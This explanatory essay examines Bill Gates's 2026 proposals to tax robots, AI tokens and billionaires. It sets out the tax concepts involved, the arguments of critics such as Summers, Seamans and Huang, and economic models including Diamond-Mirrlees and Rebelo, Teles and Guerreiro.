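# Bill Gates's 2026 call to tax billionaires and robots in response to AI

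## What Gates said in November 2026, and the tax terms needed to follow it

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and now gives his fortune away through the Gates Foundation. During 2026 he has argued that artificial intelligence means governments must change what they tax. If machines take over jobs, governments will lose tax on wages just when more people need their help, so Gates would tax the machines. AI is also making the owners of AI companies extremely rich, and Gates wants tax systems that can reach their fortunes.

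In a 2017 interview with the news site Quartz, which the World Economic Forum (2017) republished, Gates suggested taxing a robot at a level similar to the factory worker it replaces. In August 2026, in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), he called for a plan to make the good of AI outweigh the bad, including a tax on AI use. His remarks about billionaires came later, in an interview with the Financial Times.

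Most readers saw Gates's remarks in Fortune, which published them on 6 November 2026, three days after Californians voted on a state billionaire tax. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*, calls the interview recent but gives no date. Gates said the primary responsibility for dealing with inequality "will always rest with governments." Because philanthropy is voluntary, he said, nobody can expect it to be the safety net. He also said that AI will make it necessary to change tax systems, and that one of the changes must be "the ability to tax billionaires" and other very rich people.

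Gates expects rich people to give out of "whatever's left over after those new taxes are put in place", the phrase that Fortune put in its headline. He spoke warmly of "a very enlightened group" who are already asking, at a very young age, how to have the most impact and how to complement government aid in the United States and abroad. Pringle does not say whom he meant, but founders of AI companies would fit the description. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, October 2026) reported that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, held about $99 billion in its stock and had pledged 80% of it. The company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, which is roughly why Gates would not rely on pledges to fund a safety net.

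So Gates puts the tax before the gift, which is notable because he has promised "virtually all my wealth", about $100 billion by Fortune's figure, to his own foundation.

### What he left open, and what others added

In the remarks that Fortune reports, Gates says to "tax people with huge wealth" but names no rate, threshold or tax base (what the tax is applied to). His words would fit a higher top rate of income tax, a higher estate tax (a tax on what people leave at death), a tax on the rising value of shares, or a yearly tax on everything a billionaire owns. These taxes differ enormously in how much they raise and how easily rich people escape them, so citing Gates in support of any particular one goes beyond what he said.

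He had been more definite two years earlier. *Bill Gates* (Perry, 2024) quotes him as "a huge believer in the estate tax" and in more progressive taxation. The same month he told the journalist Kara Swisher, in a podcast recording that Moneywise reported, that he would set rates "quite a bit higher for rich people" and "take away 62% of what I have." A few days later, Pringle (2024) put his fortune at $163 billion, 62% of which is roughly $101 billion. Gates was talking about his own wealth, and he gave no schedule of rates and did not say whether the tax would fall once or over a lifetime. Pringle also notes that he did not want to tax the rich at the expense of entrepreneurship.

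Several statements in the November article are Fortune's rather than Gates's. "The only option" comes from the headline. In the body, Pringle writes that Gates suggests such a policy is "likely the best way forward", which is much weaker. Gates does say that change is necessary, but he is referring to tax systems generally, and taxing billionaires is one of the changes he includes. The statement that policymakers must tax wealth progressively is Pringle's paraphrase. Pringle also added the Federal Reserve figure that the richest 1% of Americans own more than half of the country's stock market, and the judgement that even Gates's $100 billion will not offset the inequality AI is likely to cause.

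The article also has a passage on taxing robots and AI tokens, which Pringle attributes to the August essay. Retellings soon merged this proposal with the call to tax billionaires. Three days later, Moneycontrol Hindi's *दान-पुण्य से नहीं मिटेगी गरीबी!* (2026) reported that Gates had called for a single "AI tax" on the super-rich and on robots. Gates does favour taxing both, but he gave different reasons for each at different times, and a person can accept either proposal without the other.

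His most formal statement since then puts more emphasis on automation than on billionaires. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, published on 4 December 2026, Gates gives the incoming Congress seven steps for its first 100 days and tells members that AI will soon be "substantially better than people at most tasks." Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, calls the letter a rare request from him for specific domestic laws, and lists among its recommendations a change in tax law to favour human employment over automation. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, uses softer wording, saying that Congress should "consider" such a change. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, includes a table of the seven steps that lists the tax rules under the fourth, alongside retraining and better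 tracking of the job market.

None of these three accounts lists a tax on billionaires among the steps, so Gates's call for one so far consists of a few sentences in an interview. Favouring employment also does not strictly require a tax on machines, since Congress could favour it to some extent by cutting the tax on wages.

### The tax terms

A *payroll tax* is a tax on wages that funds social insurance, such as state pensions. In the United States, the employer and the worker generally each pay 7.65% of the worker's wages. On a salary of $50,000, each pays $3,825 a year, for a total of $7,650.

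*Expensing* means deducting the whole cost of a machine from taxable profit in the year of purchase, instead of spreading the deduction over the machine's life. Suppose a firm buys a $50,000 robot that will last five years. If the firm spreads the cost evenly, it deducts $10,000 a year, which saves it $2,100 a year when profits are taxed at 21%. With expensing, it saves the full $10,500 in the first year. The total saving is the same, but the firm gets the money sooner.

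Gates objects to the contrast between these two rules. As Etzioni, a computer scientist, writes on the technology site GeekWire, an employer pays payroll tax on a worker every year but writes off a robot in the first year. However, firms also deduct wages in the year they pay them, so expensing alone only gives machines the same treatment as wages. The difference is that firms pay payroll tax on workers and no equivalent tax on machines.

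A *robot tax*, broadly defined, is any tax that raises the cost of using machines in place of workers. It can apply to buying the machines, owning them or the work they do. Both a special levy on factory robots and a rule ending expensing for equipment that automates jobs would count.

Software needs a different measure, and the usual candidate is the *token*, a small unit of text or other data that an AI model processes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. AI companies commonly charge by the token. If a company charges $5 per million tokens, a job that uses two million costs the customer $10, and a 10% *token tax* adds $1. TechSpot describes Gates's version as a way to make replacing workers with AI more expensive, with the revenue going to people who lose their jobs.

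A token tax can be based on revenue as well as the number of tokens. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has proposed a bill that would measure both the tokens a company sells and its revenue from AI sales, and tax whichever is higher. In an interview with DealBook, the New York Times's business newsletter, excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said a company could otherwise reduce its tax by redefining the token. The rate would start low and rise if AI began to cause serious job losses.

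The vocabulary for great fortunes is separate. An *income tax* falls on what a person receives in a year, a *wealth tax* on the value of what the person owns. Take a founder with $1 billion in shares that pay $10 million in dividends. An income tax of 40% comes to $4 million. A wealth tax of only 2% comes to $20 million, because it applies to the whole billion. (The rates are illustrative.)

If the shares then rise to $1.5 billion and the founder sells none of them, the extra $500 million is an *unrealised gain*, and most income taxes do not apply to it until the founder sells. This is the main reason raising the top rate of income tax can have surprisingly little effect on people whose fortunes consist of stock, and it is probably part of what Gates means by the "ability" to tax billionaires. A government that wants to tax such gains has to value them every year, and their value fluctuates.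 Fortune published his remarks on a day when a fall in share prices had just taken billions off the fortunes of the world's richest people.

A tax is *progressive* when the share it takes rises with the amount taxed. If an income tax takes 10% of the first $50,000 and 40% of the rest, someone who earns $50,000 pays $5,000, or 10%, while someone who earns $500,000 pays $185,000, or 37%. Income taxes and wealth taxes can both be progressive, so a call for more progressive taxation is not necessarily a call for a wealth tax.

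The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers; most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. If a country earns $100 and its workers get $60, the labour share is 60%. Suppose AI lifts the country's income to $120 and workers still get $60. The share drops to 50%, although nobody's pay has fallen. A government that relies on taxing wages then collects no more than before, even though the economy has grown by a fifth. If wages fall, it collects less, and Etzioni points out that taxes on those wages pay for the safety net.

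### Where the sides stand

Gates wants to tax both machines and great wealth. Etzioni would sign the robot tax "tomorrow" but rejects the new institutions Gates wants. He also rejects "Human Reserved", Gates's name for work that society keeps for people even if machines could do it.

A second camp opposes taxing robots. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) cites two critics from the 2017 debate. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the robot tax "protectionism against progress." Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, argued that it would discourage firms from buying robots and so slow economic growth, and that it would also hold down hiring and wages where robots help workers instead of replacing them. Both were writing before the current AI boom, and Seamans explicitly based his conclusion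 on the data available then. Opponents of a robot tax may still support taxing the rich. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects Gates's remedy but says "I'm in favor of taxes."

Other critics agree that the public should get a larger share of what AI earns, but would collect it from company profits or through ownership of company shares. DealBook put the economists' argument for higher corporate taxes to Casar. Tokens are an input, something a business uses up to make something else. A tax on an input changes how the business works, whether or not it makes a profit, while a tax on profit applies after the firm has chosen the most profitable mix of people and machines. Gates could reply that he wants to change that mix, because he thinks earning a wage gives a person more than income.

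Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. If AI is displacing few workers, there is little reason to accept the drawbacks of slowing it down. If the tax system already favours machines over workers, a robot tax might remove a distortion, where Summers and Seamans expect it to create one. Both Gates's tax and Casar's need a definition of a robot or a token that companies cannot evade, and a tax on billionaires has to work even though they can move and need not sell their shares. How much the gifts that Gates expects out of "whatever's left over" would help displaced workers depends on how large they are relative to a government's budget, and on whether the donors choose to spend them on those workers.

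## Gates's case for taxing robots, AI use and great wealth

Gates's argument begins with a forecast that AI will destroy many jobs for good. People who doubt this often point to American farming, where machines took over most of the work and later generations found jobs in offices. In his August essay, Gates argues that this may not happen again, because the move from farms to offices took several generations and the new jobs needed human thinking, which no machine could replace then but AI can now. If software takes over a paralegal's work and the savings create new jobs elsewhere, software may be able to do those jobs too.

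Gates told the New York Times that AI will also spread across the whole economy, leaving little room for one industry to take in people who lose their jobs in another. The interview also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He expects the disruption to take about a decade, because AI runs on devices people already own, takes instructions in ordinary language, and can learn a job from the same training video as a new recruit. The personal computer took about twenty years to change office work much, because developers had to write the software, prices had to fall and people had to learn to use it.

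Gates thinks the biggest change will come when AI makes almost no mistakes, because firms will then no longer need someone to check its work. Until then, AI replaces only part of a job.

He compares the result with the Great Depression. In 1933 about 25% of American workers were unemployed, and unemployment stayed in double figures for much of the next decade, but it fell once demand and investment returned. Gates says AI may not push unemployment that high, but he worries that an economic recovery would not bring these jobs back. He allows for exceptions such as software engineering, where lower costs will create new demand and offset part of the loss. Physical work will take longer to automate, though he told GeekWire that capable robots are "only a couple of years" away.

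All this is a prediction, and Gates used to predict something quite different. In early 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he had brushed off fears of mass unemployment and looked forward to a three-day working week. He told the New York Times that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he found better than himself at the subject he knows best, was one of the things that stunned him this year. That is good evidence about programming, but weaker evidence about loan officers or builders, and very little evidence about how many new kinds of job will appear. Gates admits that he is making "a hell of a claim." In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, he sees "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" if nothing changes.

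### Who gains, and who pays for the safety net

Gates then argues that the gains from AI will go to a small group. He describes a spiral in which one company adopts AI and uses the savings to cut its prices, and its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. If no existing company adopts AI, a start-up will, so an employer that would rather keep its staff can't hold out for long.

This explains why adoption would speed up, but it doesn't really explain why owners would get most of the gains. If companies pass their savings on as lower prices, their customers benefit, and many of those customers are workers. For a small group to get most of the benefit, some companies must keep their prices well above their costs (the leading AI developers are the obvious candidates), or workers must lose more in wages than they gain from cheaper goods. Either could happen, but Gates argues for neither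 in the essay. This gap matters most for his later call to tax billionaires, which depends more than the robot tax does on owners getting most of the gains.

Gates's point about government revenue is easier to accept. People who work fewer hours pay less income tax and are also the ones who need retraining and benefits. Pringle noted that the essay came out just after US government borrowing had reached $40 trillion, so there is little spare money to cover the difference. Employers pay payroll tax on workers but can usually deduct the full cost of a robot immediately. Gates says this "nudges you toward replacing people with machines," though how much it does so in practice is a separate question.

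If all of this is right, governments need new revenue, and taxing machines would raise some while also weakening the incentive to replace people. The need for revenue does not by itself require a robot tax, since a sales tax could raise the same money. Gates's case for a robot tax also depends on the claim that replacing workers does enough harm to be worth slowing down. The August essay does not propose a tax on great fortunes. Gates added that proposal in November, and it follows most naturally from the claim about who gains.

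### The robot tax from 2017 to 2026

Gates's proposal to tax robots first became widely known through his interview with Quartz's editor, Kevin Delaney, *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*. He gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays income tax and social security tax on it. If a robot does the same work, Gates said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level." Fortune (2017) took this to mean that the robot tax would equal the combined taxes the business and the worker would have paid.

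A single worker with no children would have owed about $5,600 in federal income tax in 2017. Adding the $7,650 of payroll tax brings the total to a little over $13,000 a year for each worker replaced.

Delaney asked whether such a tax would discourage innovation. Gates answered that governments should be willing to "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat" while they found out which communities were suffering and which retraining programmes worked. He expected machines to become good enough at warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at about the same time, within twenty years, which he thought would leave too many people needing new work at once. He was nevertheless hopeful about where they would go. He said that schools needed smaller classes, elderly people needed carers, and there was "an immense shortage of people to help out there," according to the transcript that the World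 Economic Forum republished. The tax would help pay displaced workers to do those jobs.

European Union lawmakers had already considered making robot owners pay for retraining, but rejected the idea that February. Jane Kim, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, read the Quartz interview and began consulting technology leaders and labour groups about a robot tax for the city. But most people dismissed Gates's proposal, GeekWire recalled nine years later.

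In the August 2026 essay, Gates extends the robot tax to AI tokens. This fits his expectation that the first jobs lost will be office jobs, which don't involve robots. The revenue would pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, and should reach people whose hours or wages fall as well as those who lose their jobs. He also wants the tax to be "targeted", so that it does not slow uses of AI such as making medicine and education cheaper. He calls the tax only part of the response, and ranks it below new national and international institutions for managing AI.

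He came closest to a formula in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times that aired on 29 September. The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) reported that he would define a "unit of labour" and charge "the same FICA tax that a human worker would pay" on it, whether a person or a machine did the work. FICA is the US payroll tax. TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026) adds that he thinks companies could pay it from what they save by not employing people.

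If the company owes both halves of the tax, the government collects $7,650 on the $50,000 job whether a person or a robot does it. This version therefore has the advantage that automation no longer drains the funds that pay for state pensions. But it is smaller than the 2017 version because it leaves out the worker's income tax. Taken literally, Gates's remarks cut his robot tax by more than 40%, though he was speaking in conversation and may not have meant to reduce it. Someone designing the tax would still have to choose between the two versions.

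A tax of this size would also do little to save the jobs he seems most worried about. In the essay he describes a worker on $20 an hour who loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. With the employer's half of payroll tax, the worker costs $21.53. If the company had to pay both halves for the robot, based on the worker's wage, the robot would cost $13.06. The company would still buy the robot, and the tax would have to exceed $11.53 an hour to make the worker cheaper. If the robot cost $20 an hour, the same payroll-sized tax would raise its cost to $23.06 and the worker would keep the job. The tax would therefore protect workers who cost only slightly more than the machines, and would otherwise mostly raise money. This fits Gates's modest claim that it would "slow the rush away from human labor a little".

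The Klein formula is also hard to reconcile with the exemptions Gates asked for a month earlier. The same tax on every unit of labour would cover an AI that reads medical scans. If medicine were exempt, a hospital would pay payroll tax on its nurses but nothing on software that replaced them, the disparity Gates objects to elsewhere. He could exempt only uses that add to care without replacing staff, but the tax authority would then have to determine which uses qualify.

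Gates still compares a taxed worker with an untaxed machine, as he did in 2017, and he is still willing to slow automation on purpose. In 2017 he thought moving displaced workers into care and teaching could leave society better off overall, but he now expects far fewer jobs than today unless governments step in. He also now wants to keep machines out of some jobs altogether, whereas in 2017 he called taxation "a better way to handle it than just banning some elements of it".

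### Why tax use as well as profits

A government could tax the profits that machines bring in instead of the machines themselves. In 2017, Gates told Quartz that some of the money could come from the profits of "labor-saving efficiency" and some from a more direct tax (ITPro, *Robot workers should pay their fair share in tax, says Bill Gates*). In 2026 he has concentrated on the direct tax. He hasn't given a full argument against relying on profits, but his reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct.

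Suppose a company can get an hour's work from a person for $21.53 or from an AI system for $20, and sells the result for $30. It makes $8.47 with the person and $10 with the AI. A 21% tax on profits reduces these amounts to $6.69 and $7.90, so the company still chooses the AI, as it would at any profit tax rate below 100%. A tax of $3.06 on using the AI cuts the profit from the AI to $6.94 before the profit tax, so the company keeps the person.

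Gates wants to change that choice. He told Klein that AI being cheaper "doesn't mean society has to do that", according to The News International.

Gates's account of competition offers another reason to tax tokens or robots, though he has not made this argument himself. If rivals force a company to pass its savings on to customers, it may replace half its staff and make no more profit than before. A tax on profits would then collect nothing extra from the company, while a tax on tokens or robots would still collect something. The AI developer that sold the tokens might have large profits to tax, but it might report them in another country. The argument also counts against Gates's claim that the gains go to owners, because the more of their savings companies pass on to customers, the less owners keep.

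### Whether the economy can afford the inefficiency

Critics of robot taxes say the taxes make an economy less efficient, because companies end up using people for work that machines could do more cheaply. Gates accepts this, but replies that the critics overlook "the broader value of work for individuals and society", and that AI will bring so much innovation that countries can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed."

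The first half of the reply is stronger than Gates makes it sound. He cites research suggesting that factory closures in parts of the United States contribute to deaths from opioid overdoses. A company that closes a factory does not pay for those deaths, or for the harm to nearby shops and schools. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the standard remedy is to tax its cause. If replacing workers does harm that employers do not pay for, a tax on replacing them could make the economy more efficient.

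But people who lose factory jobs lose both their income and their work, and the effect of a closure does not show which loss does the damage. If it is mainly the loss of income, the government could let companies automate and send the workers money. Gates thinks work matters in itself, as a source of dignity and social connection. Many people would agree, but how much it matters surely depends on the job. A nurse may miss the work a great deal, while someone who copies figures between spreadsheets all day may miss only the pay. Gates himself looked forward to a three-day week not long ago, so he presumably doesn't think people need five days of work to live well. He may accept a shorter week for everyone but object to some people having no work at all. If so, rules on working hours might serve his aim better than a tax on machines.

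The second half of the reply depends on fast growth, which comes partly from the automation Gates wants to slow. As an illustration, suppose AI raises a country's growth from 2% to 4% a year. After ten years its economy is 48% larger instead of 22% larger, and a robot tax that wasted 1% of output would hardly be noticeable. But suppose the tax also slows the spread of AI enough to cut growth from 4% to 3.5%. The economy is then only 41% larger after ten years, and the gap keeps widening. Gates can call the inefficiency "little" only if the tax wastes a small share of output without slowing growth.

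Keeping the tax small limits the damage, at least at first. If a $3-an-hour tax leads a company to keep a $20-an-hour worker instead of buying a machine, the company gives up a saving of less than $3 an hour. Had the machine saved more than that, the company would have paid the tax and bought it. This does not count inventions that nobody develops because the tax makes them less profitable, and those could matter more in the long run.

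If AI is less powerful than Gates expects, there will be less growth to offset the tax's inefficiency, but companies will also replace fewer people and pay less of the tax. His proposal is harder to defend if AI can replace many workers but is only slightly cheaper than they are. The country would then lose jobs without becoming much richer, so Gates could no longer say that it can easily afford the tax and would have to base his case entirely on the value of work.

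### Human Reserved

A tax makes replacing people more expensive but still allows it. For some work, Gates wants a firmer rule, which he calls Human Reserved. In the essay, he compares it to a nature reserve, where a society could build roads but chooses not to.

Some of Gates's reasons have nothing to do with employment. The idea came partly from the carers who looked after his father, who had Alzheimer's disease. Gates called their work "irreplaceably human", GeekWire reports. He also thinks a robot should not tell a patient that an illness is incurable, even if it could do so perfectly well. Other reasons are economic. He argues that a 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction can't simply take a job in a care home and be expected to find it fulfilling.

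In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, Gates distinguishes jobs that people would keep forever from jobs that would be protected temporarily for workers too far into their careers to change. He says people are clearly better suited to things like childcare and jury service. In health care and education, he would not ban AI completely, and might protect the professions while letting their members use AI to do more.

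Gates has tried to work out how many jobs could be reserved for people. He told Axios that "in a very extreme form of it" he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs at first, "but that's as high as I can get." He worked on the problem with Claude, and according to GeekWire the ways of getting to 40% included shorter working days and earlier retirement, which spread the remaining work among more people. Even under Gates's most extreme plan, machines could compete for most of today's jobs, and the tax and the safety net would have to deal with the consequences.

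Reserving jobs for people also reduces the amount that a robot tax has to raise, because those workers keep paying tax on their wages. But employing a person in a reserved job costs more than using a machine, and patients, customers or taxpayers have to pay the difference. Gates says he does not know who should choose the jobs, how to stop companies cheating, or what happens to trade when one country lets robots make something and another does not. He expects countries to choose differently. Japan, for example, might welcome robot carers because it has too few young people to look after its elderly.

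Gates also acknowledges the political difficulty of taxing machines. He told Axios that the change he has in mind would be "greater than any in my lifetime" and that American politics is more polarised than he has ever known it.

### His record on taxing the rich

Gates has favoured higher taxes on rich people for much longer than he has worried about AI and jobs. For years he campaigned with his father for a stronger estate tax. In a blog post at the end of 2019, he called for a higher estate tax with fewer loopholes. He also wanted to tax capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, at about the same rate as wages. For someone with a very high income, the main federal rate is 20% on gains from shares held for more than a year and 37% on wages. He also suggested looking at a tax on large fortunes held for a long time, such as ten years or more.

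He was less comfortable with the wealth tax Senator Elizabeth Warren was then proposing. At a New York Times conference that November, he said he had paid more than $10 billion in tax and would have been fine with paying $20 billion, but that at $100 billion he would start calculating what he had left. He said he was joking, but also warned that very high taxes could discourage people from starting innovative companies. He still supported the estate tax in 2024.

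In his November 2026 remarks, Gates therefore proposed no new kind of tax, and he was much vaguer than in 2019. He had also put governments ahead of private efforts on inequality before, saying in the Quartz interview that on "the inequity-solving part, absolutely government's got a big role to play there". But he has added a new reason for taxing the rich. He used to argue for it on grounds of fairness and because the government needed the money, whereas in the interview that Pringle reported, he presented it as a necessary response to AI. The older reasons do not depend on his forecast about jobs.

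### His own financial interest

Gates discloses in the essay that he has benefited enormously from the technology industry and still has financial ties to it, although he has spread his investments widely. He also works with Microsoft and other AI companies as chair of the Gates Foundation. He writes that any profits from his investments will go to the foundation, and that readers can decide for themselves whether this clouds his judgement.

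The token tax seems to go against Gates's financial interest, since it would make the industry's products more expensive. But his foundation would benefit from the exemption for medicine and education, because it pays for AI projects in both fields. That is a reason to look closely at how the exemption is worded, though many people with no such ties would also want medicine to be cheap. Gates told the New York Times that his wealth and his years as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger, but he thinks he is well placed to speak because he knows the industry and no longer has a company to run.

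## The case against taxing machines, and what economic theory says about it

Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, agreed with Gates that job losses from automation were a serious problem, but saw no logic in singling out robots. Boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also replace workers, and vaccines take work away from doctors and nurses by preventing disease. To tax only the technology that destroys jobs, a government would have to distinguish it from technology that makes workers more productive. Summers doubted that Congress or any panel of experts could do this, or that the US tax authority could administer the result.

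He also pointed out that many machines do a job better as well as more cheaply. Robots help surgeons with some operations, and online booking is quicker than visiting a travel agent. Competitors soon copy such inventions, so inventors keep only a small part of the benefit, which is a standard argument for subsidising invention. Gates's concern that layoffs harm towns is an argument for a tax. Both arguments can be right, because the benefit to other people comes mostly from inventing a machine, while the harm to them comes mostly from installing it. A government could subsidise research and tax installation, although the tax would reduce the reward for that research.

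Summers's main objection was that a robot tax shrinks the economy, when the government could instead let it grow and share out the proceeds. He took the argument from the theory of international trade. A country that sells wheat and buys cars is in much the same position as one that has invented a machine for turning wheat into cars, so anyone who opposes tariffs should also oppose a tax on machines. This is what he meant by "protectionism against progress." He added that a country that taxed technology would probably drive production abroad.

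Instead, Summers wanted better education and retraining, investment in infrastructure, wage subsidies for people who struggle to find work, and possibly government jobs. A wage subsidy can do much of what Gates wants from a robot tax. If a worker costs an employer $21.53 an hour and a robot costs $20, a $2 subsidy keeps the worker in the job just as a $2 tax on the robot would. But the government would have to pay the subsidy for every eligible worker, including the many whom no employer was about to replace.

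In *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed*, published the same year, Seamans argued against a robot tax because robots often work alongside people. If a robot fetches the boxes so that a warehouse worker can pack more orders, a tax on the robot makes the worker less productive and less worth hiring. In *Tax not the robots*, a later article for the Brookings Institution, he cited Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), who found that robots in Japanese nursing homes complemented the staff and reduced turnover. Seamans would rather narrow the gap between taxes on capital and labour and help displaced workers find new jobs.

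Jensen Huang of Nvidia is more optimistic than either of them. In August 2026 he told Fox Business that AI would be "a net job creator", as Pringle reported in *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). He accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs and that the affected workers will need support. But he says companies hire more people when they become more productive, because most want to grow, and he expects strong demand for skilled manual workers as the United States rebuilds its industry. He is "perfectly fine" with higher taxes on the very rich. Nvidia sells the chips that many AI models run on, so a token tax, unlike a tax on billionaires, would reduce demand for its products.

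Huang's claim about companies can be true without supporting his claim about the economy. The studies that Seamans reviewed for Brookings found that employment fell at companies that did not adopt robots when their competitors did. In some cases, those losses outweighed the gains at the companies with robots. A chief executive can truthfully report that automation led to more hiring at their company even if the industry employs fewer people.

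### The production efficiency theorem

Summers imagined 50 people who can make robots that do the work of 100. Suppose a country has 200 workers who each produce and earn $100 a day, for a total of $20,000. Robots take over 100 of the jobs. Fifty of the displaced workers make and maintain the robots for the same $100 a day, and the other 50 find new jobs that pay only $60. The country now produces $23,000 a day: $10,000 from the workers who kept their jobs, $10,000 from the robots and $3,000 from the people in new jobs. The robots' owners keep $5,000 after paying the robot makers.

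The 50 people in new jobs have lost $2,000 a day between them. If the government takes $2,000 a day from the owners and gives it to those 50 people, nobody is worse off than before, and the owners are still $3,000 a day better off. Suppose the government taxes robots instead. A robot costs $50 a day for each job it does, so it saves an employer $50. A tax of $60 a day per job would stop employers from buying any robots. The country would go on producing $20,000, the tax would raise nothing, and people would lose the chance to share an extra $3,000 a day.

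In this example, a tax of $20 per job would raise the $2,000 without doing harm, because each robot saves employers $50 and they would still buy it. But real machines vary in how much they save, and the tax would stop employers from buying any machine that saved less than $20. Employers would still buy those machines if the government taxed the owners' profits instead.

The example also depends on what the displaced workers do next. If the 50 people never find another job, the country still produces $20,000. The only gain is their free time, and replacing their lost wages would take all of the owners' $5,000. Summers could answer that these people would be free to build more robots. Gates would presumably reply that machines may soon do that work too.

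In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved much more generally that, under certain conditions, the best tax system keeps production *efficient*, even if the government has to raise money through taxes that distort people's other choices. Production is efficient when the economy could not make more of one good without making less of another or using more inputs. Under those conditions, the government can tax what people buy and earn, but it should not tax the things that firms use to make other things, such as steel, software or robots. Unlike a tax on bread, which changes what people eat, a tax on ovens changes how bakers bake, so the country gets less bread from the same flour and labour.

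The proof separates the prices that households face, *q*, from the prices that firms face, *p*. The tax on each item is *q* − *p*. Because *q* includes take-home wages, households' wellbeing depends only on *q*, as does *x*(*q*), the list of what they choose to buy and how much they choose to work. Suppose a robot tax has made production inefficient, so that firms could supply everything in *x*(*q*) and have something left over. The government can then change *q* slightly, for instance by cutting the tax on food. People are better off, and firms can meet the extra demand from what was left over. The original tax system therefore wasn't the best one. Such an improvement is always possible until *x*(*q*) reaches the limit of what firms can produce, at which point production is efficient.

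The proof requires the government to be able to set every price in *q* separately, including the take-home wage for each kind of work. Firms must be competitive and have no profits that escape tax, or households' incomes would also depend on *p*. Prices must also reflect all costs, which they do not if layoffs harm a town and employers do not pay for it.

The theorem does not limit how much the government may take from the rich. Huang accepts higher taxes on great wealth but rejects a tax on machines, which is close to the policy the theorem supports.

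### When the tax system cannot separate winners from losers

In practice, governments do not set different income tax rates for different occupations. A paralegal and an electrician who both earn $60,000 face the same rates, even if AI is about to ruin one career and improve the other. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro examined Gates's proposal and showed that a robot tax can be worthwhile when income tax rates do not vary by occupation.

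The model has two kinds of worker. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, so cheaper robots widen the wage gap between the two groups. The government wants to help routine workers. It can see how much people earn, but not which kind of worker they are or how many hours they work.

If routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers earn $40, a routine worker earns $800 in a 40-hour week. If the government offers a payment to everyone with that income, a non-routine worker can qualify by working only 20 hours. A larger payment gives non-routine workers more reason to cut their hours, which limits how generous the government can be.

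Now suppose a robot tax raises the routine wage to $21 and reduces the non-routine wage to $38. A routine worker earns $840 a week, and a non-routine worker needs about 22 hours to earn the same. Cutting hours to collect the payment is now slightly less attractive, so the government can make the payment slightly larger. The best robot tax balances this benefit against the output lost because firms use fewer robots.

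In the 2020 revision of the paper, Rebelo and his co-authors fitted the model to US wages and occupations from 1987 to 2017. They calculated the best tax on robot purchases if the cost of robots kept falling at its past, fairly slow rate, and again if it fell as fast as computer prices did from 1995 to 2015.

| | 2018–2027 | 2028–2037 | 2038–2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fall in robot costs: best robot tax | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
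| Slow fall: non-routine wage divided by routine wage | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.63 |
| Fast fall in robot costs: best robot tax | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Fast fall: non-routine wage divided by routine wage | 1.36 | 2.79 | 5.12 |

The tax falls to zero because people in the model choose an occupation when they are young and can never change it. A robot tax helps older workers who are already in routine jobs. But the government wants young people, who can still choose, to learn non-routine skills, so it avoids making routine work too attractive. Once the older workers retire, the government no longer has a reason to tax robots.

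When robots get cheaper quickly, inequality grows much more, but the best tax on robots falls to zero sooner. This is partly because discouraging the use of very cheap robots wastes more output. Routine workers also work fewer hours, so raising their hourly wage helps them less. If robots did all the routine work, the best tax would be zero because there would be no routine wages left to raise.

This result offers limited reassurance about AI, because in the fast case 99% or more of young people move into non-routine jobs, which robots make more valuable. Gates doubts that AI will leave enough jobs of that kind. When Rebelo and colleagues fixed the number of people in each occupation in advance, so that taxes could not affect career choices, the best robot tax was higher and approached zero only gradually.

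The overall gain from the tax is small, equivalent to raising consumption by 0.21%, or about $105 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Some older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, while the non-routine workers already in the labour force lose about as much. Even if a government promised to end the tax, it would later want to bring it back to help a new group of older workers stuck in routine jobs. If young people expected this, fewer of them would train for other work.

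Rebelo and colleagues reject one of Gates's reasons for the tax, which is to replace lost revenue from taxes on wages. In their model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so there is no loss to replace.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also assume that everyone faces the same income tax, but they allow for many kinds of worker and don't assume exactly how robots and people combine in production. They call the benefit of a robot tax "predistribution" because the tax changes what people earn before income tax.

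Costinot and Werning imagine raising the robot tax slightly and adjusting the income tax so that people at each point in the income distribution are as well off as before. If the government has money left over, the robot tax was too low. The answer depends largely on how much robots change wages at different income levels, which economists can measure. Costinot and Werning therefore do not have to decide how much a society should dislike inequality.

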